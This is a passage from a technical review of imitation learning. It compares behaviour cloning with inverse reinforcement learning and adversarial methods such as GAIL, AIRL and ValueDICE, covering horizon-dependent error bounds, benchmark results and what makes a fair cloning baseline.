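| Dense: up to 1 per decision, so $R = H$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert) / n$ |

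The quadratic term remains only with dense rewards and separate parameters. With dense rewards and shared parameters, the lost return grows in proportion to $H$, but so does the largest possible return, so the fraction lost stays the same.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on a loss of order $H/n$ for every policy class in the dense, shared case, even if it can query the demonstrator, it knows the dynamics, and mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help on particular tasks. In one of their constructions, a trip has only two decisions, and the demonstrator's first choice is very complicated. A clone needs a lot of data to learn that choice, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn a simple correction for the second decision.

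Log loss has a smaller advantage over 0-1 loss, which counts the wrong decisions, than the headline result suggests. If the demonstrator and all the candidate policies are deterministic, a clone with zero training errors has the same horizon-free guarantee under 0-1 loss. Foster and colleagues argue that this guarantee is fragile, because a training error of $\epsilon$ can reduce reward by $RH\epsilon$ under 0-1 loss but only by about $R\epsilon$ under log loss. The extra $H$ arises because they average the 0-1 error over decisions but total the log-loss error over each trip. The more practical advantages of log loss are that it is easy to optimise and works for demonstrators who vary their choices.

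### Demonstrators who vary their choices

If the driver being imitated always makes the same choice at a corner, one logged turn can rule out a candidate policy, but if the driver goes east with some unknown probability, one turn north rules out very little. With 100 passes through the corner, the estimate of a probability near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 passes in total.

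The guarantee has the same square-root dependence on the data. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$, Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic demonstrators is

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the demonstrator's varied choices affect its return. It is zero if the demonstrator picks at random between equally good roads, and it never exceeds $R^2$. With dense rewards it can be as large as $H^2$, and the number of trips needed for a useful policy then grows quadratically with the horizon, even when parameters are shared. Foster and colleagues prove that querying the demonstrator does not remove this dependence in general. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount, the number of trips needed grows only linearly with $H$.

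In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved a faster rate of about $1/n$ in expectation for policies stored as tables, even with a stochastic demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that no such rate can hold with constant probability, and suspect that the faster rate in expectation is specific to tables. A rate in expectation lets overestimates in some datasets cancel underestimates in others, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate for a single dataset.

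### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by changing the horizon while holding the number of logged trips fixed. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player chooses among nine actions from the screen image. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each clone had the same architecture but started from new random weights. They made the demonstrators deterministic and scaled rewards so that they averaged at most 1.

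In Walker2d, the clone's loss of return barely changed as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data.

The text task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. A small GPT-2 model generated the demonstrations, and another of the same size imitated it. The loss rose with the number of symbols to complete. It also rose slightly with task length in a driving game with obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex on longer tasks. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the demonstrator's network weights, grew sharply for brackets and only a little for driving. This fits the theory, but the explanation was made after the fact. The explanation also means that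 "independent of horizon" describes tasks that get longer without getting harder.

The experiments are weaker evidence for log loss in particular. Clones trained with squared error did about as well in Walker2d and in the driving game. In BeamRider, squared-error training failed even with 500 trips, but the researchers suspect a numerical or tuning problem. Log loss had one practical advantage in Walker2d. During training, its value on held-out trips closely tracked the clone's return, whereas held-out squared error was similar for policies with quite different returns.

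### When no candidate policy is right

Giving the clone the demonstrator's own architecture was meant to ensure realizability. Realizability can still fail in practice, since a driver may remember roadworks that the clone cannot see, or a small language model may have to imitate a larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that log-loss cloning can again get worse as the horizon grows.

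Suppose there are only two candidate policies. Policy A matches a deterministic driver on 999 trips out of 1,000, but on the remaining trip, a detour, it gives each of the driver's actions a probability of only 0.01. Policy B matches the driver except at one corner of each trip, where it chooses the driver's action with probability 0.5. Policy A is the better copy, since B goes wrong on half of all trips.

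A's expected log loss per trip is $0.001 \times 4.605 \times H$, while B's is 0.693 at any horizon. Cloning therefore selects A at 100 decisions, where A's loss is 0.46, and B at 200 decisions, where A's loss is 0.92. More data would not help, because these are already expected losses. If A gave probability zero to even one action on the detour, its loss would be infinite and cloning would select B at any horizon.

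Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect by an approximation factor, the ratio of the clone's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator to that of the best policy in the class, once data are plentiful. For log loss, this factor grows at least in proportion to $H$, and it can be infinite when some policies give demonstrated actions zero probability. A modified log loss can keep the factor to roughly $H$ if the demonstrator's action probabilities are available. No objective that adds up a loss for each decision can do fundamentally better, including the objectives used in interactive methods such as DAgger.

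The data contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator that compares whole trajectories keeps the factor constant at any horizon, but it requires an impractical min-max optimisation. For a simple class of language models, they also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds under misspecification if some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence. This divergence grows quickly when a policy gives low probability to anything the demonstrator does, so policy A would not count as close on long trips.

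Learning a reward does not by itself prevent misspecification. Maximum causal entropy IRL maximises the same likelihood as cloning, so a poor class of rewards can lead to the same kind of choice between A and B. But if the rewards are linear in features, then given enough data and the true dynamics, the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations even if the demonstrator is not soft-optimal. It therefore also matches the demonstrator's return under any reward linear in those features.

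*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) has a similar goal. It treats IRL as a game between a policy and a reward, and seeks a policy that performs well under every reward in a given class, without assuming that the learner can represent the demonstrator. This goal is weaker than copying the demonstrator's whole distribution of trips, so Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bounds do not directly apply.

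### Small steering errors

Continuous actions cause a different problem. If the demonstrator steers at exactly 10 degrees and the clone at exactly 10.01, the Hellinger distance between their policies is as large as it can be, and Foster and colleagues' theorem gives no useful guarantee. Strictly, the theorem does not cover their Walker2d experiment either, because the demonstrator was deterministic while the clone's policy was Gaussian.

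Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. In the tasks they construct, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes exponentially larger errors when it acts by itself than on the demonstrator's data. An error of 0.001 degrees that grows by 10% per step would reach about 14 degrees after 100 steps.

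The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other, and the logs are not enough to tell which system produced them. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either demonstrator. Any policy that does imitate risks destabilising one of the systems.

This result applies to every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including IRL without further interaction. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. Learning a reward is therefore no substitute for knowing the dynamics.

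Changing the form of the policy can also help. The lower bound for stable systems does not cover policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or diffusion policies, whose randomness depends on the state. In simulations of the hard system, a clone trained with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. All of these policies still did worse in the long run than applying no control, because the system was stable by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system may be unstable, then without interaction the error must grow exponentially on some tasks, whatever the policy class.

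### How much a map can save

For small tasks with discrete actions, we can put a number on the value of knowing the dynamics. Take a policy stored as a separate table for each step, with rewards of up to 1 per decision and $|S|$ states. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues showed that cloning loses about $|S|H^2/n$. With known dynamics and a deterministic demonstrator, their algorithm loses at most about

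$$\min\Big\{H\sqrt{|S|/n},\; |S|H^{3/2}/n\Big\}.$$

With 100 states, 100 decisions and 100,000 logged trips, this comes to 1 point of return out of a possible 100, compared with 10 for cloning, ignoring constants and logarithms. Five months later, in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed that the algorithm is computationally efficient and that no method can improve on its $H^{3/2}/n$ dependence on $H$ and $n$.

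They also found that assuming the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward, as many IRL methods do, can help when the dynamics are known. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, the loss then falls to order $1/n$. The 2020 paper had found that the assumption does not help when the dynamics are unknown.

Adversarial imitation can make a similar saving, at least when data are scarce. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare published bounds after scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. To lose at most $\Delta$ in return, cloning a deterministic demonstrator with tables takes about $H|S|/\Delta$ trips. The adversarial method in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* takes about $|S|/\Delta^2$, with no dependence on the horizon, in a special class of tasks. With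 100 states and 100 decisions, the figures are:

| Acceptable loss of return, $\Delta$ | Trips for cloning | Trips for the adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 10 million | 100 million |

These bounds omit constants and logarithms. According to them, the adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations than cloning only while the acceptable loss is above $1/H$, and cloning needs fewer when higher accuracy is required.

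A learner without a map can explore through trial runs instead. MB-TAIL, an algorithm from 2023, needs about $\sqrt{H}\,|S|/\Delta$ demonstrations from a deterministic demonstrator, or 10,000 trips at a loss of 0.1. With four actions, its bound on trial runs is about 400 million. That many runs may be feasible in a fast simulator but not in a car.

These savings in demonstrations are limited to tabular settings and special classes of task. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) similarly summarises the literature as showing that knowing or sampling the dynamics improves the dependence on the horizon in tabular settings, and allows imitation when the demonstrator's actions are missing from the data. For general policy classes, the bound on the number of demonstrations Li and colleagues' algorithm needs has the same form as the bound for log-loss cloning with stochastic demonstrators, but it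 depends on the complexity of the reward class instead of the policy class. The algorithm therefore helps when the reward class is the simpler of the two.

In the most recent work, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026, *Provable Benefits of Regularization*) add penalties to both the reward and the policy in adversarial imitation. The gap in the penalised objective falls as $1/n + 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of trial runs, even with a stochastic demonstrator. This rate is faster than Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ but does not contradict it, because that bound is on lost return. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that the success of cloning rules out any general claim that interaction is necessary.

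### What to check in a cloned baseline

When an IRL method beats a clone on long tasks, the theory gives two things to check before crediting the learned reward.

One is the loss. A clone trained with log loss on discrete actions has the horizon-free guarantee under realizability. For continuous actions, the form of the policy matters at least as much as the loss, so a baseline that predicts one action at a time with squared error may be easy to beat. A diffusion policy, or a policy that predicts several actions at once (action chunking), would be a stronger baseline.

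The other is whether the policy class can represent the demonstrator. A clone that sees only the current camera image cannot copy a driver who remembers the last road sign, however much data it has. If the demonstrator is deterministic and its actions are discrete, researchers can check this with the held-out log loss, which should approach zero as they add trips. If the loss levels off well above zero, either the class is too small or training has failed. If the demonstrator varies its choices, the loss levels off at the demonstrator's own entropy, which is usually unknown, so it is more practical to give the clone a larger network or a longer history and see whether its return on long trips improves.

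## How has cloning fared as the baseline in published comparisons?

IRL outperformed cloning in the best-known comparisons from 2004 to 2019, often by a wide margin. Later work narrowed the gap by tuning cloning as carefully as the methods it was compared with, adding regularisation and training on complete recordings. In almost all of these tests, the IRL learner also had a map or a simulator, which plain cloning does not use.

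### Copying a demonstrator on a large grid

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) compared IRL with three policies that copied the demonstrator directly. The experiments used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. About one region in ten carried a reward. Each action had a 30% chance of failing, in which case the learner moved at random. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

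The IRL algorithm used one reward feature per region and the exact dynamics to build a set of policies. In each round it found the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperformed every policy in the set by the widest margin, computed the optimal policy for those weights and added it to the set. It stopped once this margin was small enough.

The simplest copying policy repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell that appeared in the recordings and moved at random elsewhere. With a deterministic demonstrator, this tabular policy minimises the cross-entropy loss. The other two policies treated each region as a single state. One chose each direction as often as the demonstrator had in that region, and the other always chose the demonstrator's most frequent direction there.

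Averaged over 20 grids, IRL came close to the demonstrator's return after a few recorded trips, while the copying policies needed far more. The region-based copying policies did better than the cell-by-cell one at first. They never reached the demonstrator's return, because a single rule for all 256 cells in a region cannot represent the optimal policy.

The comparison favoured IRL, which had to estimate only 64 weights for regions whose boundaries it was given, while the cell-by-cell clone had to learn the right move in 16,384 cells. Abbeel and Ng also scored IRL by the best policy in its set, and picking that policy requires the true reward. They did not test a neural network clone, which could have generalised between neighbouring cells. The result is good evidence that having a map and the right features helps, but weaker evidence that learning a reward does.

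Abbeel and Ng also proved that the number of trips their algorithm needs depends on the number of features and not on the number of cells. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's return with probability $1-\delta$, using $k$ features, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trips. The bound is loose. With 64 features, 95% confidence and an acceptable loss of 10% of the largest possible return, it asks for about 100,000 trips, whereas a few were enough in the experiment.

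### How generative adversarial imitation learning works

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete planning problem in every round, which is impractical for a simulated robot with many joints. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether someone who only wants a policy needs to learn a reward first.

Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. They proved that if the reward can be any function, maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. An algorithm could therefore match the occupancy measures directly.

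Exact matching fails with a small log because it rules out every state and action missing from the log. IRL algorithms avoid this by restricting or penalising the reward, and Ho and Ermon showed that each such choice corresponds to a way of comparing occupancy measures. For example, allowing only linear rewards corresponds to comparing feature expectations. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a penalty that corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure built from two KL divergences.

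Each round of GAIL has three steps:

1. The current policy makes some trial runs in the simulator.
2. A classifier, the discriminator, takes a gradient step towards distinguishing the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement-learning step towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The size of this step is limited, so that a noisy gradient cannot change the policy too much.

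The reward for a state-action pair is $-\log D(s,a)$, where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's probability that the pair came from the learner. Suppose a turn at some corner makes up 3% of the driver's decisions but only 1% of the learner's. An ideal discriminator gives $D = 0.01/(0.01+0.03) = 0.25$, so the turn earns a reward of 1.39. If the frequencies were swapped, $D$ would be 0.75 and the reward only 0.29. The higher reward leads the learner to take the turn more often, and the reward falls as the learner's frequency approaches the driver's.

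When the learner matches the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is the same for every action. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reward that explains the behaviour after training. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu et al., 2018) changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it once training ends.

### GAIL against cloning

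Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, most of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Clones and GAIL policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

The table gives some of their published scores as percentages, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the demonstrator's. The learner moves a simulated arm to a target in Reacher and controls a walking or running body in the other five tasks.

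| Task | Recorded trips | Cloning (%) | GAIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 / 11 / 18 | 82 / 95 / 98 | −61 / 95 / 89 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | −4 / 19 / 63 / 84 | 101 / 96 / 106 / 108 |
| Hopper | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 1 / 28 / 54 / 95 | 101 / 101 / 101 / 100 |
| Walker | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 0 / 89 / 19 / 24 | 73 / 102 / 104 / 102 |
| Ant | 4 / 11 / 18 / 25 | 39 / 73 / 62 / 77 | 76 / 79 / 72 / 98 |
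| Humanoid | 80 / 160 / 240 | 13 / 37 / 59 | 107 / 106 / 108 |

GAIL outscored behaviour cloning in every walking and running task at every dataset size. Its lead was widest with the smallest dataset in each of these tasks except Walker. Cloning narrowed the gap considerably in HalfCheetah and Hopper as the dataset grew. In Reacher, cloning scored far higher than GAIL with four trajectories, and an entropy bonus raised GAIL's score only to 28%.

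GAIL's win over cloning did not extend to IRL-style methods in general. Ho and Ermon also ran two older methods that restrict the reward to a combination of fixed features. In Ant, both did worse than a random policy at every dataset size. In HalfCheetah with 25 trajectories, they scored 502 and 870, against 3,719 for the cloned policy.

Cloning's results in Walker are hard to trust. The score fell from 89% with 11 demonstration trips to 19% with 18. More data should not lower the score, but each walking score comes from 50 trips by a single trained policy, so one bad training run could explain the drop. Ho and Ermon repeated the training, with seven random starts, only for Reacher and the three simplest tasks.

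Overfitting may also have hurt the clones. Ho and Ermon held out 30% of the state-action pairs and stopped training each clone when its error on them stopped falling. They describe no other protection against overfitting. With four trajectories of about 50 pairs each, this left about 140 pairs to train the HalfCheetah network, which has about 12,500 parameters.

GAIL also trained on far more experience of the task than cloning did. In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, it trained for 500 rounds of 50,000 simulated steps, or 25 million steps per policy. Humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that training the demonstrators from the true reward took about as much interaction, and they suggest starting GAIL from a cloned policy to reduce the amount it needs.

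### Keeping one step in twenty

Ho and Ermon subsampled their demonstration trajectories, leaving only about 50 state-action pairs in each. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes keeping one step in 20 as the standard protocol in earlier adversarial work. At that rate, 50 pairs represent a trajectory of about 1,000 steps.

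Thinning the demonstrations hurts a clone more than it hurts a learner with a simulator. If a log of the driver's trips keeps only every twentieth corner, a clone has nothing to copy at the 19 corners in between and has to generalise to them. A learner that can drive the roads has to cross those corners to get from one recorded corner to the next, and it will learn from its trial runs which turns work.

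Leaving steps out of the recordings is especially harmful when a trip depends on one decision. At the junction between the motorway and the muddy track, a single complete recording shows the correct turn. If the recorder keeps every twentieth step, starting from a random offset, each trip has a 5% chance of including the junction. Four trips have a 19% chance of including it at least once, and 25 trips have a 72% chance. The horizon-free guarantee for log loss assumes complete trips, so it does not cover a clone trained on these subsampled ones.

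When movement is smooth, neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so thinning removes less information than the number of deleted steps suggests. Fifty pairs spread over a whole trip are probably more useful than 50 consecutive ones.

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) says that discarding most of the recorded data makes differences between methods easier to see but has little practical justification. Someone who has recorded a complete trip would rarely have a reason to discard 95% of it. The paper also notes an earlier finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that cloning is competitive with GAIL on large datasets.

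### Matching actions or visited states

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods beat cloning, since both recover the demonstrator's policy exactly when they work perfectly. They wrote each method as minimising a divergence between learner and demonstrator, and found two differences between the methods.

Cloning matches the demonstrator's actions in the states that the demonstrator visited. GAIL and AIRL match the joint frequencies of states and actions, so they also push the learner to visit the same states. Cloning and AIRL also differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. Cloning minimises it from demonstrator to learner, and AIRL from learner to demonstrator. AIRL's direction favours doing only things that the demonstrator often did.

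To separate the two explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a variant of AIRL, called FAIRL, that matches states but keeps cloning's direction. The relation to cloning follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. Writing $\rho_D$ and $\rho_\pi$ for the demonstrator's and the learner's frequencies,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_D(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_D(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big).$$

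The first term on the right is cloning's objective, and the second measures the difference in visited states. FAIRL minimises the sum.

The state term can be much larger than the action term. Suppose a learner takes the motorway 90% of the time at the junction with the muddy track, and drives perfectly on it. Averaged over the driver's 100 decisions, the action term is only 0.001. But the learner spends about 10% of its time on the track, which the driver never uses, so the state term is 0.104, about 100 times as large. Both terms are zero if the learner copies the junction perfectly.

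AIRL and FAIRL compute different rewards from the discriminator's output. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward is $h$, the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's frequency to the learner's. A turn that the demonstrator takes three times as often as the learner gets a reward of 1.10, and one that the learner takes three times as often as the demonstrator gets −1.10. FAIRL's reward is $-h e^h$, which looks backwards because it gives −3.30 for the first turn and 0.37 for the second. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as the policy first spreading out into places the demonstrator rarely visits and then moving inwards towards the common ones.

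They trained all the methods on 4, 16 and 32 trajectories in four MuJoCo tasks, keeping one of every 20 steps. Every method had the same policy architecture and a similar tuning budget. The table gives average returns over three training runs for the smallest and largest datasets, and includes DAgger only for the largest.

| Task | Cloning, 4 / 32 trips | AIRL, 4 / 32 trips | FAIRL, 4 / 32 trips | DAgger |
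|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 / 872 | 8,043 / 8,347 | 7,924 / 8,302 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 82 / 147 | 6,024 / 5,984 | 6,607 / 6,365 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 1,804 / 726 | 3,979 / 4,433 | 4,297 / 4,807 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 1,435 / 2,253 | 3,393 / 3,425 | 3,379 / 3,428 | 3,460 |

FAIRL beat cloning by about as much as AIRL did, although it minimises the divergence in the same direction as cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching visited states accounts for most of IRL's advantage. DAgger's scores support this conclusion, because DAgger is still supervised learning but trains on states that the learner visits.

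Their evidence against an effect of the divergence's direction is weaker, and they say it neither supports nor rules one out. Their demonstrators did not need several distinct habits. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, from the same year, focuses on demonstrators that have several. It argues that copying any one habit is often enough, and that both GAIL and cloning can wrongly blend them. A learner that minimises the divergence from learner to demonstrator can instead commit to one side of a traffic island.

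The size of the gap is also somewhat suspicious. Eight times as many trips barely helped the clone in Ant and coincided with a lower score in Walker. In HalfCheetah, the clone reached about a tenth of DAgger's return with 32 trips, whereas Ho and Ermon's clone had reached 84% of its demonstrator's score with 25. The demonstrators differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment indicates that state matching can be the main advantage of a well-run IRL method, but it need not explain all of a gap this large.

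Matching states can work where cloning cannot, because it doesn't need recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push an object, though not very well, using only a target distribution of positions made from lines and points.

### The same tuning budget for every method

Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared cloning with six newer methods in one codebase and gave each the same number of tuning trials. Three of the six (GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL) are adversarial. The other three derive a reward without training a discriminator against the policy.

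- Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) uses a fixed similarity measure to reward pairs that resemble the demonstrations. It can also penalise pairs that resemble the learner's own recent behaviour.
- Random expert distillation (RED) trains one network to predict the output of another, random network on the demonstrated pairs. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar pairs, so a small error earns a high reward.
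- Disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL) trains several clones and rewards the learner for staying where they agree.

The demonstrations came from a partly trained reinforcement-learning agent in PyBullet, another physics simulator. Each dataset had a million steps, and keeping one in 20 leaves about 50,000 pairs. Ho and Ermon used 200 to 1,250 pairs in the comparable tasks. The table shows average returns over five training runs. The last column shows PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that the IRL methods use, trained on the true reward.

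| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GMMIL | AIRL | GAIL | PPO, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 571 | 629 | 591 | 270 | 421 | 936 |
| HalfCheetah | 787 | 509 | 226 | 24 | −863 | 1,299 |
| Hopper | 1,078 | 1,006 | 1,193 | 445 | 13 | 1,114 |
| Walker2D | 1,107 | 220 | 645 | 322 | 281 | 536 |

Cloning had the highest average of all seven methods in Ant and HalfCheetah, came second to GMMIL in Hopper, and was last in Walker2D. Arulkumaran and Lillrank judged GMMIL the best overall, described cloning as competitive in the lower-dimensional tasks, and saw no clear ranking among the rest. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. However, GMMIL used over 10 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as the others.

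GAIL matched the demonstrator in Hopper in 2016, but later failed there almost completely with a different simulator, reward formula and reinforcement-learning algorithm. A comparison can make cloning look good because GAIL was poorly tuned, just as it can make IRL look good because the clone was.

The Walker2D results also show how much an IRL method depends on its reinforcement learning algorithm. Even with the true reward, PPO reached less than half of the demonstrations' return. Several IRL methods did about as well as that, so a better learned reward might not have helped them. PPO's weakness can't explain the clone's score, because cloning doesn't use PPO.

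The experiment used only one dataset size per task, so it can't show how much data cloning needs to catch up. The results are consistent with clones being strong when data are plentiful, but Walker2D is an exception even with 50,000 pairs.

Demonstrators trained in a simulator may also be a poor guide to human demonstrators. Arulkumaran and Lillrank say that Orsini and colleagues, in a large study of design choices in adversarial imitation published the same year, discuss how human data can differ so much from artificial data that the best form of the learned reward changes.

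### ValueDICE and a regularised clone

An IRL method that beats cloning without any trial runs would be more impressive, because it would have no information that the clone lacks. ValueDICE, an adversarial method that Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2020, appeared to do this when it outperformed a clone in several MuJoCo tasks using a single recorded trajectory and no simulator.

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the result, then gave reasons to discount most of it. ValueDICE is designed to match the demonstrator's state-action frequencies, but without trial runs its objective contains only states from the recording. Like the cross-entropy loss, it has no term for a corner that the driver never visited, so the learner cannot learn from it how to get back on course.

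They proved two special cases for policies stored as tables. When ValueDICE's discount factor is 0, the cloned policy is an optimal solution to its objective. For a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences in frequencies, the cloned policy is the only optimal solution, given one recorded trip and a finite horizon. They expect the same of other offline adversarial methods but have not proved it. During training, ValueDICE also reduced the squared error that a clone minimises directly.

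If the objectives are so similar, something else must explain the difference in scores, which Li and colleagues traced to regularisation. ValueDICE's code included a penalty that restrains the network's weights, but the clone was trained without one. When they trained the clone with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it nearly matched the demonstrator too.

The earlier clone's architecture also weakened it. Kostrikov and colleagues had the clone predict a mean and a variance for each action, using a network with shared hidden layers, to match the stochastic policy in ValueDICE. Li and colleagues found that sharing the layers made the clone considerably worse, and they used one that predicts only the mean. Using the same architecture for both methods was meant to be fair, but it suited ValueDICE better than the clone.

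ValueDICE's success also depended on complete recordings. Its objective links each state to the next one, and it failed when Li and colleagues removed steps from the recordings. GAIL and a later adversarial method did better on the incomplete recordings with the help of trial runs. ValueDICE therefore did well in the same conditions that suit behaviour cloning.

Li and colleagues argue that the benchmark is easy for cloning. In these MuJoCo tasks, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the body starts each episode in much the same posture. A clone that closely copies one complete episode will therefore pass through nearly the same states again, so its errors have little chance to compound. Real driving is less repeatable because traffic changes from day to day.

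Cloning's low scores in earlier MuJoCo papers are then harder to attribute to cloning itself. Ghasemipour and colleagues' largest datasets had about 1,600 state-action pairs, more than the roughly 1,000 in one complete episode. Their clones still did badly, while Li and colleagues' regularised clones did well. Thinning and regularisation probably both contributed, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

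### Clones as a starting point in robotics

These benchmarks used small networks and simulated bodies, so they don't settle how IRL compares with the large cloned policies now common in robotics. Recent robotics work often treats a clone as the first stage of training rather than as a competing method. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), for example, describes a way to pretrain clones that makes later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning more efficient. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a clone for the same reason.

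When a fine-tuned clone improves on the original, the cause is ambiguous. If the fine-tuning uses a known reward for completing the task, the learner receives information that is not in the demonstrations, so its success doesn't show whether a reward can be inferred from them. A test of IRL would start two learners from the same clone and fine-tune one with the inferred reward and the other with the known reward.

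*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tests cloning on a two-armed robot, with every algorithm tuned on 200 demonstrations. The cloning methods performed about as well with other settings as with the selected ones. A diffusion policy worked well with its default network, and neither it nor a method that predicts several actions at once needed the number of actions per prediction to be tuned. Needing less tuning is an advantage that a table of best scores does not show.

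### What a fair cloning baseline requires

The clone and the IRL policy should have networks of the same size and the same number of tuning trials. The tuning should include the form of the policy, since ValueDICE showed that giving both methods the same output layer is not always fairest. Researchers also need to report what they tuned for. In the two-armed robot study, the search ran each candidate setting in the environment for ten trips at each of ten points in training and kept the best average reward. This is reasonable if every method is tuned the same way, but each setting requires 100 trips and the true reward, which are not available to someone who has only a log of demonstrations.

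Regularisation is essential with a few hundred recorded pairs, and weight decay is an easy place to start. Researchers should also state their stopping rule. If they stop on held-out loss, they should hold out whole trips where they can, because neighbouring steps from one trip are nearly identical, and splitting them between the training and held-out sets makes the held-out loss misleadingly low. If they instead choose the checkpoint with the best return, they should count the trips used to measure that return as environment interactions.

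Scores also depend on how the trained policy picks its actions. With four demonstration trajectories in Hopper, Ghasemipour and colleagues' clone scored 1,435 when it took its most likely action and 764 when it sampled from its action distribution. Cloning and the method it is compared with should pick actions the same way, and results should cover several training runs, since a single run could produce a drop like the one in Walker.

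The data should include both complete and thinned trips, at several dataset sizes. Testing at a single size can favour either method. In Hopper, GAIL led cloning by 100 percentage points with 4 trips and by 5 with 25. Papers would be easier to compare if they reported both the number of trips and the number of state-action pairs.

Finally, the comparison needs to count the environment steps that only the IRL method took. In HalfCheetah, GAIL with 4 demonstrations did better than a clone with 25, so it saved at least 21 demonstrations but used 25 million simulated steps. That may be worthwhile in a simulator. On a physical robot taking 20 steps a second, it would mean two weeks of continuous practice, and recording 21 more demonstrations would probably be easier.

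When an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, reinforcement learning with a constant reward is another useful baseline. Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out that a reward that is always positive encourages a learner to stay upright for longer, whatever the demonstrator did. A constant reward can even beat some learned ones. Using it with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as an IRL method would show how much of that method's score comes from survival alone.

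## How does relative entropy IRL use its reference policy?

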